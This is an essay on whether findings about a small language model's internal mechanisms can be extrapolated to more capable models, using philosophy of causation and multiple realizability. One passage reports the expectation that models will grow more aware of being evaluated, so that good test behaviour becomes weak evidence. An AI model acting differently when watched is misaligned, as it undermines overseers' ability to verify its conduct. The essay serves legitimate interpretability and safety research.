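# Causal invariance and multiple realizability in extrapolating from a model's mechanisms to more capable models

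## Two ways to infer what a stronger model will do

Extrapolating between AI models means examining one model and drawing conclusions about another. For example, a small language model might repeat patterns found in its prompt. If the name "Ilse Vantongeren" appears near the start of a text and "Ilse" comes up again a page later, the model predicts "Vantongeren" as the next word, although the name never occurred in its training text. A model a thousand times larger could well make the same prediction through a different mechanism, so whether it will behave the same way and whether it will do so for the same reason are separate questions.

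The small model here is the studied system and the larger one is the target system. A researcher could use either of two methods to infer what the target will do. The first relies on behavioural evidence, which consists of records of a system's outputs for given inputs, with no examination of its internals. The researcher would run the small model on thousands of prompts, count how often it completes the repeated name, perhaps do the same with a few mid-sized models, and extrapolate the score to the larger model.

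The other way is to extrapolate from a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain a phenomenon. In a language model, the entities are parts of the network and the phenomenon is the behaviour. The researcher finds the parts that produce the repetition in the small model and predicts that the larger one contains parts that do the same thing. This commits the researcher to more than a score does, including what should happen if someone disables those parts and on which kinds of prompt the repetition should fail.

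The case for projecting mechanisms is that causal relations can keep holding when the conditions around them change, while mere correlations tend to break. The philosopher James Woodward made this property, called invariance, central to his account of causal explanation. If the parts found in the small model cause the repetition, a finding about them should hold across a wider range of changes, including growth in size, than a record of outputs alone.

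An objection to this is multiple realizability, the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, which philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Jaegwon Kim have long debated. A larger model might repeat names through a different mechanism, or might no longer have the small model's mechanism at all. A projection from the mechanism would then be wrong about the inside of the larger model and perhaps about its behaviour, whereas a projection from behaviour does not depend on the mechanism.

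### Inside a language model

Nearly all recent large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of "camembert", which a model might receive as "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model's task is to predict the next token. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, determine the prediction, and training changes them step by step to improve the predictions. A model's size usually means its number of parameters.

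Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the architecture by following a single token. The model turns the token into a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each of these layers adds something to the vector. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers often call a whole block a layer, as in "a six-layer model".

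An attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, scales the results and turns them into weights that sum to one, then adds up the values in proportion to those weights. For example, "bank" can pick up information from "water", "mud" and "fish" earlier in the text, so the model can treat it as a riverbank.

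The MLP layer, by contrast, processes each token position independently, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes. So attention must play some part whenever a transformer repeats something from earlier in its prompt. The best-known candidate is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It works with other heads to form a circuit, a small set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

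Training starts from random parameter values set by a number called the random seed, so two runs with the same architecture and data but different seeds produce different models. Developers sometimes save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which let others see when a component formed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what a finding about one instance lets us conclude about others.

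Trott gives a plainer version of the argument in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. A hypothetical paper might report that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a model with 14 million parameters handle noun phrases. Read literally, the finding doesn't apply to any other model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and a rerun with another seed could put the same function elsewhere. A claim about function is more likely to generalize, such as the claim that some heads in each model handle noun phrases and that knocking them out changes behaviour in a similar way. Trott treats this as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Evidence that the circuits also appear at a similar point in training, sit at a similar depth in the network or connect to similar components can strengthen the case.

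Trott made some of these comparisons for one of the simplest components, an attention head that attends to the immediately preceding token. The study used nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints. The heads emerged at about the same point in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. But in the 14-million-parameter model they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others, so only part of a finding carries over even between reruns of the same recipe.

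### Testing what a component does

Trott measured where these heads attend, which does not establish what the model uses them for. Information can be present in a network without affecting anything. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To learn what a component contributes, a researcher has to intervene on it, changing it so that any effect on the output must run through it.

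The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables a component by overwriting its output during a run, either with zeros or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both versions remove all the information in the output at once, which may include that the text is English, that it states a fact and that it concerns a certain landmark.

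Activation patching is more selective because it leaves in place whatever two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, the numbers that its components produce on that text. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. For the repeated surname, one could pair a text containing "Ilse Vantongeren" with an otherwise identical one containing "Ilse Oduya" and look for the heads whose activations switch the prediction.

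Copying from an altered prompt into a run on the original one tests whether the component is necessary. If it is, the behaviour should break. Copying the other way tests whether the component is sufficient, in which case the behaviour should return. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the surname alone, breaking just one changes nothing, and a researcher who stopped there would wrongly dismiss both. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which, after one component was disabled, others made up for about 70 per cent of its contribution.

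A patching result holds for one model and the kind of prompts used in the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against assuming that it describes behaviour on other prompts, and projecting it to a stronger model adds a second extrapolation, from one model to another. The effects of patching also appear as changes in output, which is one reason Williams and colleagues call a strict opposition between mechanistic and behavioural study misleading. Someone who projects a mechanism also has behavioural evidence and a record of how the behaviour changes when parts of the system change.

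### What makes a model "more capable"

Size is the simplest difference between a weaker and a stronger model, but rarely the only one. Barnett (2025) divides the sources of capability into more efficient algorithms and more computing power, which allows larger models and more data. A finer division helps with questions about mechanisms, because each change could have a different effect on the heads that repeat names.

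More parameters usually mean more layers and heads, which leave room for other mechanisms alongside the old one, but they can also strengthen the old one. Trott compared four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that the larger ones formed previous-token heads earlier and that those heads attended more strongly to the preceding token. The models had the same training data, so size is the main difference between them. The whole Pythia family extends to 12 billion parameters, a range close to the thousandfold step in the opening question.

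More or different training data changes what a model can learn. A model trained on far more text might have stored in its parameters a name that a smaller model can only copy from the prompt. A new architecture can remove the component itself. A network without attention has no attention heads, even if it can still repeat text from its prompt. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the vast majority of research on mechanisms has covered just three families of models, one for images and two for text. They add that future leading models may have other architectures, and leave open how far the findings would transfer.

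Better training can make a model more capable without making it larger. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about a factor of six each year. Part of this improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and its loss measures how badly it does so. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning.

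A model's loss can be a poor guide to its capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, yet scored 137 against 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from OpenAI's own figures that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, the first stage, and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

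Understanding how later training changes existing circuits is thus at least as pressing as understanding how size changes them. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, improves capabilities mainly by enhancing existing circuits. If this also held for the reinforcement learning used to train current models, which is different and often much more extensive, it would favour projecting mechanisms. A successor model may well differ from its predecessor in size, data and training at once, so a study that varies only size covers just part of the change.

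### Targets that exist and targets that do not

Some target systems already exist, but nobody has examined them for the mechanism in question. A researcher with access to such a model can test the extrapolation by looking for the expected heads and patching them. Trott considers the objection that automated tools could examine every new model and make extrapolation unnecessary, and replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike to make sense of the results. This is a good reason to want the theory, but not a good reason to rely on extrapolation for a model that researchers can examine directly.

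Researchers often can't study the stronger model directly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a chart of OpenAI's models that includes an internal one. OpenAI's staff can examine that model's internals and run experiments on it, but outsiders see only its point on the chart and have to infer most of what they conclude about it from models they can access.

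Researchers cannot patch or prompt a model that has not been built, and its designers may not even have settled on its architecture or data. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but general strength does not determine its particular behaviours. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for tracking loss across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities as loss falls further, but admits to not knowing what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them today.

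Safety conclusions about a stronger model usually have to be drawn from weaker ones. A developer deciding whether to train a stronger model needs evidence before that model exists, and the evidence can only come from its predecessors. Detailed research on mechanisms often uses much smaller models. Seeds and checkpoints are unavailable for most models, as Trott observes, so studies that need them use small public ones. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), for example, analyses a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and repeats the analysis in one with 410 million. Millière and Buckner report that PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, has 340 billion parameters, more than 800 times as many as the larger Pythia model.

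If a small model refuses dangerous requests because of a certain circuit, that finding protects users of the next model only if the next model also refuses. Developers could wait for the next model and test its behaviour directly, but Pachocki expects the dominant methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of being evaluated. Good conduct in a test would then be weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

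## The argument that mechanisms project because they are causally invariant

In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) holds that a causal explanation need only answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions. His example is a long, straight wire that carries an electric charge. Coulomb's law gives the strength of the field around the wire. A physicist can also use the law to work out how strong the field would be if the wire carried more charge or if someone twisted it into a circle, and to see that swapping copper for iron would not change the field.

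For a language model, the questions might be what it would predict if the surname were missing from the prompt or if a researcher disabled one attention head. Whether the answers also hold for a stronger model depends on what Woodward's account requires to stay constant and under which changes.

### Interventions and the range of a relation

A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. To test whether the reading itself causes storms, someone would have to change the reading without changing the pressure. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, suggests using a random number generator to pick a high or low reading and driving a nail through the dial to hold it there. Storms would occur as before, but the reading would no longer correlate with them.

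Nailing the dial is an intervention. An intervention on one variable, X, with respect to another, Y, changes X and affects Y, if at all, only through X. A drug trial violates this requirement if patients learn that they are getting the drug and hope itself helps them recover. The intervention must also be uncorrelated with any other causes of Y, apart from those on the path through X. A trial violates this requirement if the healthier patients end up in the treatment group. A natural process with the right causal properties also counts as an intervention.

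A relation is invariant if it continues to hold when other things change. Nearly any true statement remains true under some changes. If all the coins in someone's pocket are dimes, they remain dimes whatever the weather. But a penny dropped into the pocket does not become a dime, so being in the pocket doesn't make a coin a dime. Woodward therefore requires a causal relation to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates, as well as under changes in the background.

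A relation need not survive every change to count as invariant. Woodward developed this account further in *Making Things Happen* (2003), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) summarises using the example of a spring. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force F with which a spring pulls back when extended by X, where k is a constant for that type of spring. The law correctly predicts the force for each extension within a certain range, but if someone pulls too hard, the spring breaks and the law no longer describes it. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range, though it too fails where general relativity becomes important. Invariance therefore comes in degrees, and a relation can explain what happens inside its range even if nobody knows exactly where the range ends.

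Woodward borrows an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo that resembles the choice between behaviour and mechanism. Speed tests on a flat, dry road could establish a very accurate relation between the position of a car's accelerator pedal and the car's top speed. A driver could rely on this relation, but a hill, a headwind, a different fuel or a set of clean spark plugs would change it. The physical principles that govern the engine's parts would still hold. These principles are clearly more invariant, because they hold under every change that leaves the pedal relation intact and under others that don't.

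In many pairs of relations, each holds under some changes that break the other, so a researcher has to judge which changes matter. Economists want their basic relations to hold when prices and people's information change, but care little about whether they would hold after brain surgery. For someone forecasting a stronger AI model, the changes that matter are the differences between that model and the one studied, such as more parameters, other training data and further training.

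### The argument and its gap

The case for projecting mechanisms in AI models starts from an analogy with Haavelmo's car, in which a language model's outputs correspond to the pedal relation and its circuits to the engine.

1. Causal relations continue to hold under some range of interventions and changed conditions, while mere correlations break under intervention.
2. A mechanism that researchers have found by intervening on a model's parts consists of causal relations, while a record of the model's outputs contains only correlations.
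3. Moving from the studied model to a more capable one is a change in the conditions under which these relations hold.
4. So the mechanism is more likely than the pattern in the outputs to hold in the more capable model.

The second premise draws the contrast in the wrong place, as explained below. But the argument would fail even if that premise were true, because the third premise treats a different model as if it were the same model in new surroundings. Woodward's definition of an intervention requires the same individual to change from one value of a variable to another. He doubts that anyone has a coherent idea of changing a raven into a kitten, so there is no such thing as an intervention on what kind of animal something is.

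Woodward applies the same reasoning to springs. Suppose that one version of Hooke's law, with the same constant, describes both a plastic spring and a copper one. The law then has a wider scope, which is Woodward's term for applying to more kinds of thing. But there may be no well-defined way to turn a plastic spring into a copper one, and if so, the law is not invariant under that change. Conversely, a law could be highly invariant even if only one spring in the universe obeyed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of researchers who understand a neural circuit in one kind of animal and then learn that many other kinds have it too. This tells them nothing more about what the original circuit's behaviour depends on.

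The same holds for the circuit that repeats "Vantongeren". Thousands of ablations and altered prompts can show how the small model would behave under changes to that model. But invariance in the small model doesn't show whether a larger model contains the circuit, which is a question of scope. The argument also needs the premise that the target has the same mechanism and operates within the range where that mechanism works. This premise makes the conclusion reasonable, but it is close to what the researcher set out to discover. Philosophers of science call this difficulty the extrapolator's circle.

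One way to narrow the gap without assuming the answer is to follow the mechanism through checkpoints when a developer makes a model more capable by training it further. The successor is then arguably the same network with changed parameters. This doesn't work for a larger model that starts from random parameters.

The other is to treat the training process as the system under study. A researcher can intervene on a training recipe by changing the number of parameters while keeping the data fixed, then check whether the same kind of head forms each time. Trott did this for previous-token heads by comparing four Pythia sizes. Such evidence can show that the link between a recipe and a mechanism is invariant across some range of sizes. Collecting it requires a series of models, so even the most thorough study of one circuit in one model cannot provide it.

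### Cartwright's criticism

The first premise is also less straightforward than it looks. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (2003), Cartwright objects that philosophers usually assume the link between causation and invariance or support it only with examples. She also objects that they use "intervention", "invariance" and "causal claim" in several senses. Under some combinations of these senses, the claim that causation and invariance are linked is false.

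Cartwright therefore defines two versions of each term and proves two sets of results. The first theorem is about equations that correctly describe how some quantities vary together. Such an equation states a causal law if and only if it is invariant in all the variables on its right-hand side, taken singly or in any combination. To test for invariance in a variable, one considers systems much like the original, except that the variable has a fixed value and the laws that determined it no longer apply. A barometer with a nail through its dial is an example. The second set of results concerns changes in the values of causes within a single system. Cartwright thinks "invariance" is not a natural word for what these results describe, although Woodward sometimes uses it that way.

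The theorems cover only deterministic systems whose laws are linear equations. Even for these systems, *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention* (Kawalec, 2013) argues that the first theorem's inference from causal correctness to invariance fails for a class of cases, and that the converse inference relies heavily on modelling assumptions. Transformers are not linear, so neither the theorems nor this dispute applies directly to them.

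Cartwright's practical warning is easier to apply. The altered versions of a system that the test requires may not exist for anyone to observe. Economists often face this problem, but researchers with full access to a neural network can make the altered versions themselves. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate the variables inside such a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with brains, economies or the weather. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for a model whose internals researchers can access.

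### Behavioural tests are interventions too

The second premise contrasts causal knowledge of a model's internals with mere correlations in its behaviour, but changing a prompt is also an intervention. If a researcher deletes "Vantongeren" from the opening sentence, keeps every other word and sees the prediction change, then the surname's presence caused the earlier prediction. Geiger and colleagues represent a model's behaviour as a simple causal model in which the input variables connect directly to the output variables. Researchers learn less from a single score on a fixed set of questions, because the questions differ in many ways at once. Well-designed behavioural tests can establish causal relations between inputs and outputs, and these relations may be invariant over a wide range of prompts.

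Such tests leave out the intermediate steps. Similarly, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Philosophers disagree about how much this omission matters, and the disagreement centres on what they call phenomenological laws. The usual example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without referring to molecules.

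Woodward argued in 2017 that models can explain without describing mechanisms, as long as they capture what depends on what, and criticised mechanists for denying this. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reply that mechanists such as Craver don't deny it, and that whether such a model explains depends on what someone wants explained. The gas law helps explain why a balloon popped while its owner was heating it with a hair dryer, because that is a question about what caused an event. Why gases expand when heated is a question about how the parts of a system produce a regularity, and the law only restates that regularity in mathematical form.

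Siegel and Craver seem right on this point, and their distinction carries over to language models. A well-tested input-output relation can explain why a particular prompt led to "Vantongeren", but not why the model follows that relation rather than another. Projecting to a stronger model depends on the second explanation, because the stronger model might follow a different relation.

Knowledge of the parts also helps researchers judge where a relation will fail. The gas law becomes inaccurate when attraction between molecules matters or when the molecules take up much of the space. The van der Waals equation corrects for both, with one constant for the attraction and another that depends on the diameter of the molecules. Woodward uses it as an example of a relation that holds over a wider range than the simpler law. Someone who knew only the measurements behind the simpler law would have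 little reason to expect it to be inaccurate in a dense gas.

Similarly, if a model copies a surname by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, a misspelt first name should disrupt the copying, because the tokens no longer match. Behavioural tests could reveal this too, but only if somebody thought to try misspelt names. This advantage of mechanistic evidence does not depend on the flawed argument above, but it helps with a stronger model only if that model copies names in the same way.

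### Carrying an effect from one population to another

Statisticians describe more exactly what has to stay the same, because they often know a cause's effect in one population and want to know it in another. In *Causal Inference Across Populations*, Weinberger (2015) imagines a woman who can taste whether the bartender poured the gin or the tonic first. She gets 95 drinks out of 100 right, which is excellent evidence that the order of pouring affects her verdicts, but she might lose the ability entirely if the room were a few degrees warmer.

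*Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) treats such cases mathematically. It uses P(y | do(x)) for the probability of an outcome y when someone sets a variable to x, rather than just observing x. A storm is likely given a low barometer reading, but its probability given do(low reading) is just the usual rate of storms, because forcing the dial to a low reading doesn't affect the weather.

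In the kind of case that matters here, researchers have experimental results from a source population and only observations from the target. Biologists who experiment on animals to learn about humans are in this position. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) provide an algorithm that finds a transport formula, a rule for combining the two sorts of data into an unbiased estimate for the target. In the simplest case the formula is

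P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks the target population, and z is a characteristic on which the populations differ. The formula takes the effect that researchers measured in the source for each value of z, weights it by how common that value is in the target, and adds up the results.

Let x mean that the full name appears early in a prompt and y that the model later completes the surname correctly. Let z be 1 if the second mention spells the first name as before and 0 if it contains a typing error. Suppose that, in experiments on the studied model, the probability of a correct completion is 0.9 when z = 1 and 0.3 when z = 0. If 80 per cent of the studied model's prompts have the correct spelling, its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78. If only 20 per cent of the target model's prompts do, the formula predicts 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42 for that model,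 whereas carrying over the studied model's overall rate would predict 0.78.

The prediction of 0.42 is correct only if the target also succeeds 90 per cent of the time on correctly spelt names and 30 per cent of the time on misspelt ones. *SCM and meta analysis* (2021), a note on Bareinboim and Pearl's work, states the condition formally as a requirement that the outcome be independent of which population a case comes from, once x and z are known. A stronger model could easily violate this condition. If the target recognised most typing errors and succeeded on 80 per cent of the misspelt names, its true rate would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82. The formula corrects for a different mix of prompts but not for a model that handles the same prompt differently, which is the main worry when the target is more capable.

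The 0.9 and the 0.3 could come from purely behavioural experiments, so the formula does not itself favour mechanisms. Knowing the mechanism can suggest which characteristics, such as spelling, belong in z. It can also give reason to think the effects are the same in both models, provided there is independent evidence that the target has the mechanism.

Knowing the intermediate steps can help in another way, which Weinberger illustrates with the effect of employment on reoffending. Having a job might keep former prisoners from reoffending partly because it gives them more money. A researcher who knows this can compare wages in two cities to learn something about how the effect will differ between them, without repeating the whole study. Employment might also affect reoffending in other ways, such as by leaving people less free time, and Weinberger describes techniques that isolate the effect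 through money even when nobody has measured the others. The effect of money on reoffending could still differ between the cities, so the comparison only reduces the uncertainty.

A researcher with access to a larger language model could similarly check whether any of its heads attend from the second "Ilse" to "Vantongeren". This is much less work than a full set of patching experiments, but a positive result would support only one step of the projected mechanism.

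### Causal abstraction in neural networks

A claim about a mechanism has to be about function to carry over between models, as Trott argued. Geiger and colleagues use the theory of causal abstraction to state such claims exactly. A simple algorithm is an abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a part of the network, and intervening on the variable has the same result as intervening on that part. They call this correspondence an alignment.

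Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. If the shapes are two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "false".

Now suppose someone replaces the algorithm's result for the second pair with its result from another input, in which the second pair was two triangles. Both pairs now count as matching, and the answer becomes "true". If the network works this way, copying the activations of the corresponding neurons from that other input should also switch its answer to "true". Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. In a neural network it is usually activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts what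 each patch should do.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm, and used code to confirm that the two agree on all 81 possible inputs and on every interchange intervention, including 531,441 that combine a starting input with two others. They also discuss a network that learned the task through training. The algorithm isn't apparent from that network's weights, but researchers found a rotation of its activations under which the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. When a match is imperfect, Geiger and colleagues measure it by the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

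This applies Woodward's idea to neural networks in a form that researchers can test, and it sets a much higher standard than agreement on outputs. But the result covers only the inputs and interventions in the test. The alignment for the hand-built network assigns a meaning to only three input patterns, one for each shape, so agreement on all 81 inputs does not establish what the network would do with a hexagon.

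An algorithm can even pass every test and still be wrong about how the network works. Suppose each test prompt mentions "Ilse Vantongeren" twice before the final "Ilse". A researcher proposes an algorithm that retrieves the surname from the first mention, but the network retrieves it from the most recent one. Since the two mentions always agree, the algorithm correctly predicts every output, as well as the effect of patching in a surname retrieved from another prompt. It fails when a text introduces Ilse Vantongeren, reports her marriage and then calls her Ilse Oduya. More varied prompts would expose this mistake, but a researcher can vary only what seems relevant, and people may give a more capable model texts that nobody thought to test.

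Still, the framework clarifies the premise missing from the argument for projection, that the two networks share a mechanism. They share one, at a given level of detail, if the same algorithm is a faithful abstraction of both. To show this, a researcher has to find and test an alignment between the algorithm and each network, which requires access to the target's internals.

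## The argument that one behaviour can rest on different mechanisms

Philosophers have long asked whether creatures that behave alike must also work alike. Some held that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state, so that being in pain is a certain kind of activity in the nervous system. Hilary Putnam (1967), in *The Nature of Mental States*, pointed out that the same physical and chemical state would then have to occur in a mammal, a reptile and an octopus whenever the animal was in pain, and could never occur in a creature that feels no pain. The theory also has to cover every other mental state, so it is false if, for example, hunger has one physical correlate in mammals and another in octopuses.

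Putnam thought it unlikely that pain has the same physical correlate in every creature that feels it, but he treated this as an empirical question. Evolution might have produced a single correlate, since octopuses and mammals evolved their eyes separately, from different kinds of cells, and Putnam describes the results as virtually identical structures. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other internal states. Any physical state that fills this role realizes pain, so physical states of several different types could realize it.

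Putnam remarked that similar behaviour in two systems is a reason to suspect a similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. If a small and a large model both complete "Ilse" with "Vantongeren", both probably keep track in some way of what followed "Ilse" before, but they are less likely to do so with the same arrangement of attention heads.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to other sciences. His example from economics was Gresham's law, a generalization about monetary exchange which holds that bad money drives out good. People exchange money by handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or by signing a cheque, and a physical description that covered all of these would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". Economists can still generalize about monetary exchange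 because what the exchanges have in common is not physical.

Laws outside basic physics have exceptions, and Fodor expected scientists to explain them by looking at the underlying mechanisms. Since the mechanisms vary between systems, the exceptions may too. A generalization about behaviour could therefore be mostly true of two systems but fail in different cases for each.

### Kim's jade

Fodor concluded that the higher-level sciences can pursue their own generalizations. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted multiple realizability for the sake of argument and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Kim's argument depends on projectibility. A generalization of the form "All Fs are G" is projectible if each F found to be G makes us more confident that the next F will be G. "Everyone in this room is either first-born or an only child" is not projectible.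 Asking everyone in the room could verify it, but one person's answer is not evidence about the next person's.

The generalization that jade is green covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Suppose collectors have examined millions of pieces of jade, found all of them green, and then learn from their records that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. "Jade is green" combines a claim about each mineral, and the collectors have tested only the claim about jadeite, even though every green piece in their records was an instance of the generalization.

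Kim supports this with a more general argument, which the philosopher Ned Block (1996) illustrates in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* with a hypothetical group of 50,000 arthritis patients who all improved on ibuprofen. Each of them also belongs to the wider group of people who have arthritis or lupus. The claim that ibuprofen helps everyone in this wider group entails that it helps people with lupus. So if the patients' improvement confirmed the first claim, it would also confirm the second, even though none of them had lupus.

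One objection is that any legitimate category can be split in this way. Emeralds are either African or non-African, yet green African emeralds surely support the claim that all emeralds are green. Kim answers that emeralds from different continents resemble each other in the ways that matter. Jadeite and nephrite, however, differ in microstructure, which determines many of a mineral's other properties.

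Kim then applies the lesson to pain. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This holds for humans because of how the human brain is wired. If Martians also feel pain, but through a very different physical mechanism, the human results give us no reason to expect that such pains would make Martians anxious. Kim concludes that if pain is multiply realized, there is no single science of pain, only separate theories for humans, reptiles and Martians, each based on its own mechanism. Each theory may have to cover a group narrower than a species, and Kim allows that the physical basis of pain could even change within one organism over time.

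Tests of name-copying in a hundred small language models could have the same problem as the collectors' records. If all hundred models use an induction head, they are like samples of jadeite, and a larger model that copies names in another way is like nephrite. The number of small models tested does not make the results any more applicable to the larger one.

### Two replies to Kim

McClamrock (1993), in *Emergence Unscathed*, finds an ambiguity in Kim's argument. Kim holds that scientists classify things by their causal powers, and infers that pains with different physical bases must belong to different scientific kinds. A classification based on every causal power of each physical state would separate these pains. But Kim's conclusion requires every causal classification to separate them, and scientists often use more abstract classifications. Astronomers, for example, group orbiting bodies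 by mass, position and movement, and ignore their chemical composition.

McClamrock's best example is a variable in a computer program. While the program runs, the variable may move from one memory location to another, or from memory to disk, and the machine may compress it. The physical states that implement it typically share nothing that distinguishes them from the states that implement other variables, yet a programmer can predict what the program will do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports a similar reply by Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, that having a mass of one gram is a perfectly projectible property even though a vast range of things can have it.

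These replies establish that different mechanisms can support a common generalization, but they leave open how to tell whether this is true of a particular generalization. Block's reply goes further by giving two reasons why different realizations should resemble each other. The first is that the laws of nature limit the ways of building something that can do a given job. Block calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films but a real teacup lacks the necessary structure. The second is that selection, learning and design push different systems towards the same function. For example, manufacturers make pens from many materials, but hardly any pen dissolves in ink.

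Some properties of a system therefore carry over from one mechanism to another, and others don't. Block gives an example of one that doesn't. During the Second World War, US Air Force dentists discovered that pilots in unpressurised planes felt pain from old dental work if the dentist had done it without local anaesthetic. Natural selection is very unlikely to have favoured this effect, and there is little reason to expect it in a creature whose pain has a different physical basis.

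Block's example of a property that does project comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones, and Shepard found that the probability of its doing so falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the stimuli in an abstract psychological space. The curve fits pigeons looking at colours and people listening to Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would design a creature to generalise this way, given some simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. Block would expect the same curve in the next evolved creature tested, and even in an all-purpose artificial one.

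Projectibility thus comes in degrees and depends on the property in question. Block thinks a million green pieces of jadeite are probably at least some evidence about nephrite, since there are presumably a limited number of ways to make a stone that looks like jade.

Block also warns that stories about selection are easy to invent. For example, distracting pain seems useful because it makes the sufferer attend to the injury, but it would hinder someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle. For most traits, nobody knows whether evolution selected them or they are by-products of something else.

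### Three conclusions from the same premise

A forecaster can draw three conclusions from multiple realizability. The first, in the spirit of Kim, is that behavioural generalizations are unsafe to extrapolate because the underlying mechanisms may differ. The second is that findings about mechanisms are unsafe to extrapolate because the more capable model may use a different mechanism. The third, in the spirit of Block, is that behavioural generalizations are safe to extrapolate wherever selection or design produces the same function, regardless of the mechanism.

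A little notation shows where they part. Let m be the probability that the target has the mechanism found in the studied system. Let p be the probability that the target behaves as predicted if it has that mechanism, and q the probability that it does so if it has some other. The forecast of its behaviour is then correct with probability

mp + (1 − m)q

Suppose that m is 0.6 and p is 0.95. If q is also 0.95, the forecast has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the mechanism makes no difference. If q is 0.3, the chance is 0.57 + 0.12, or 69 per cent.

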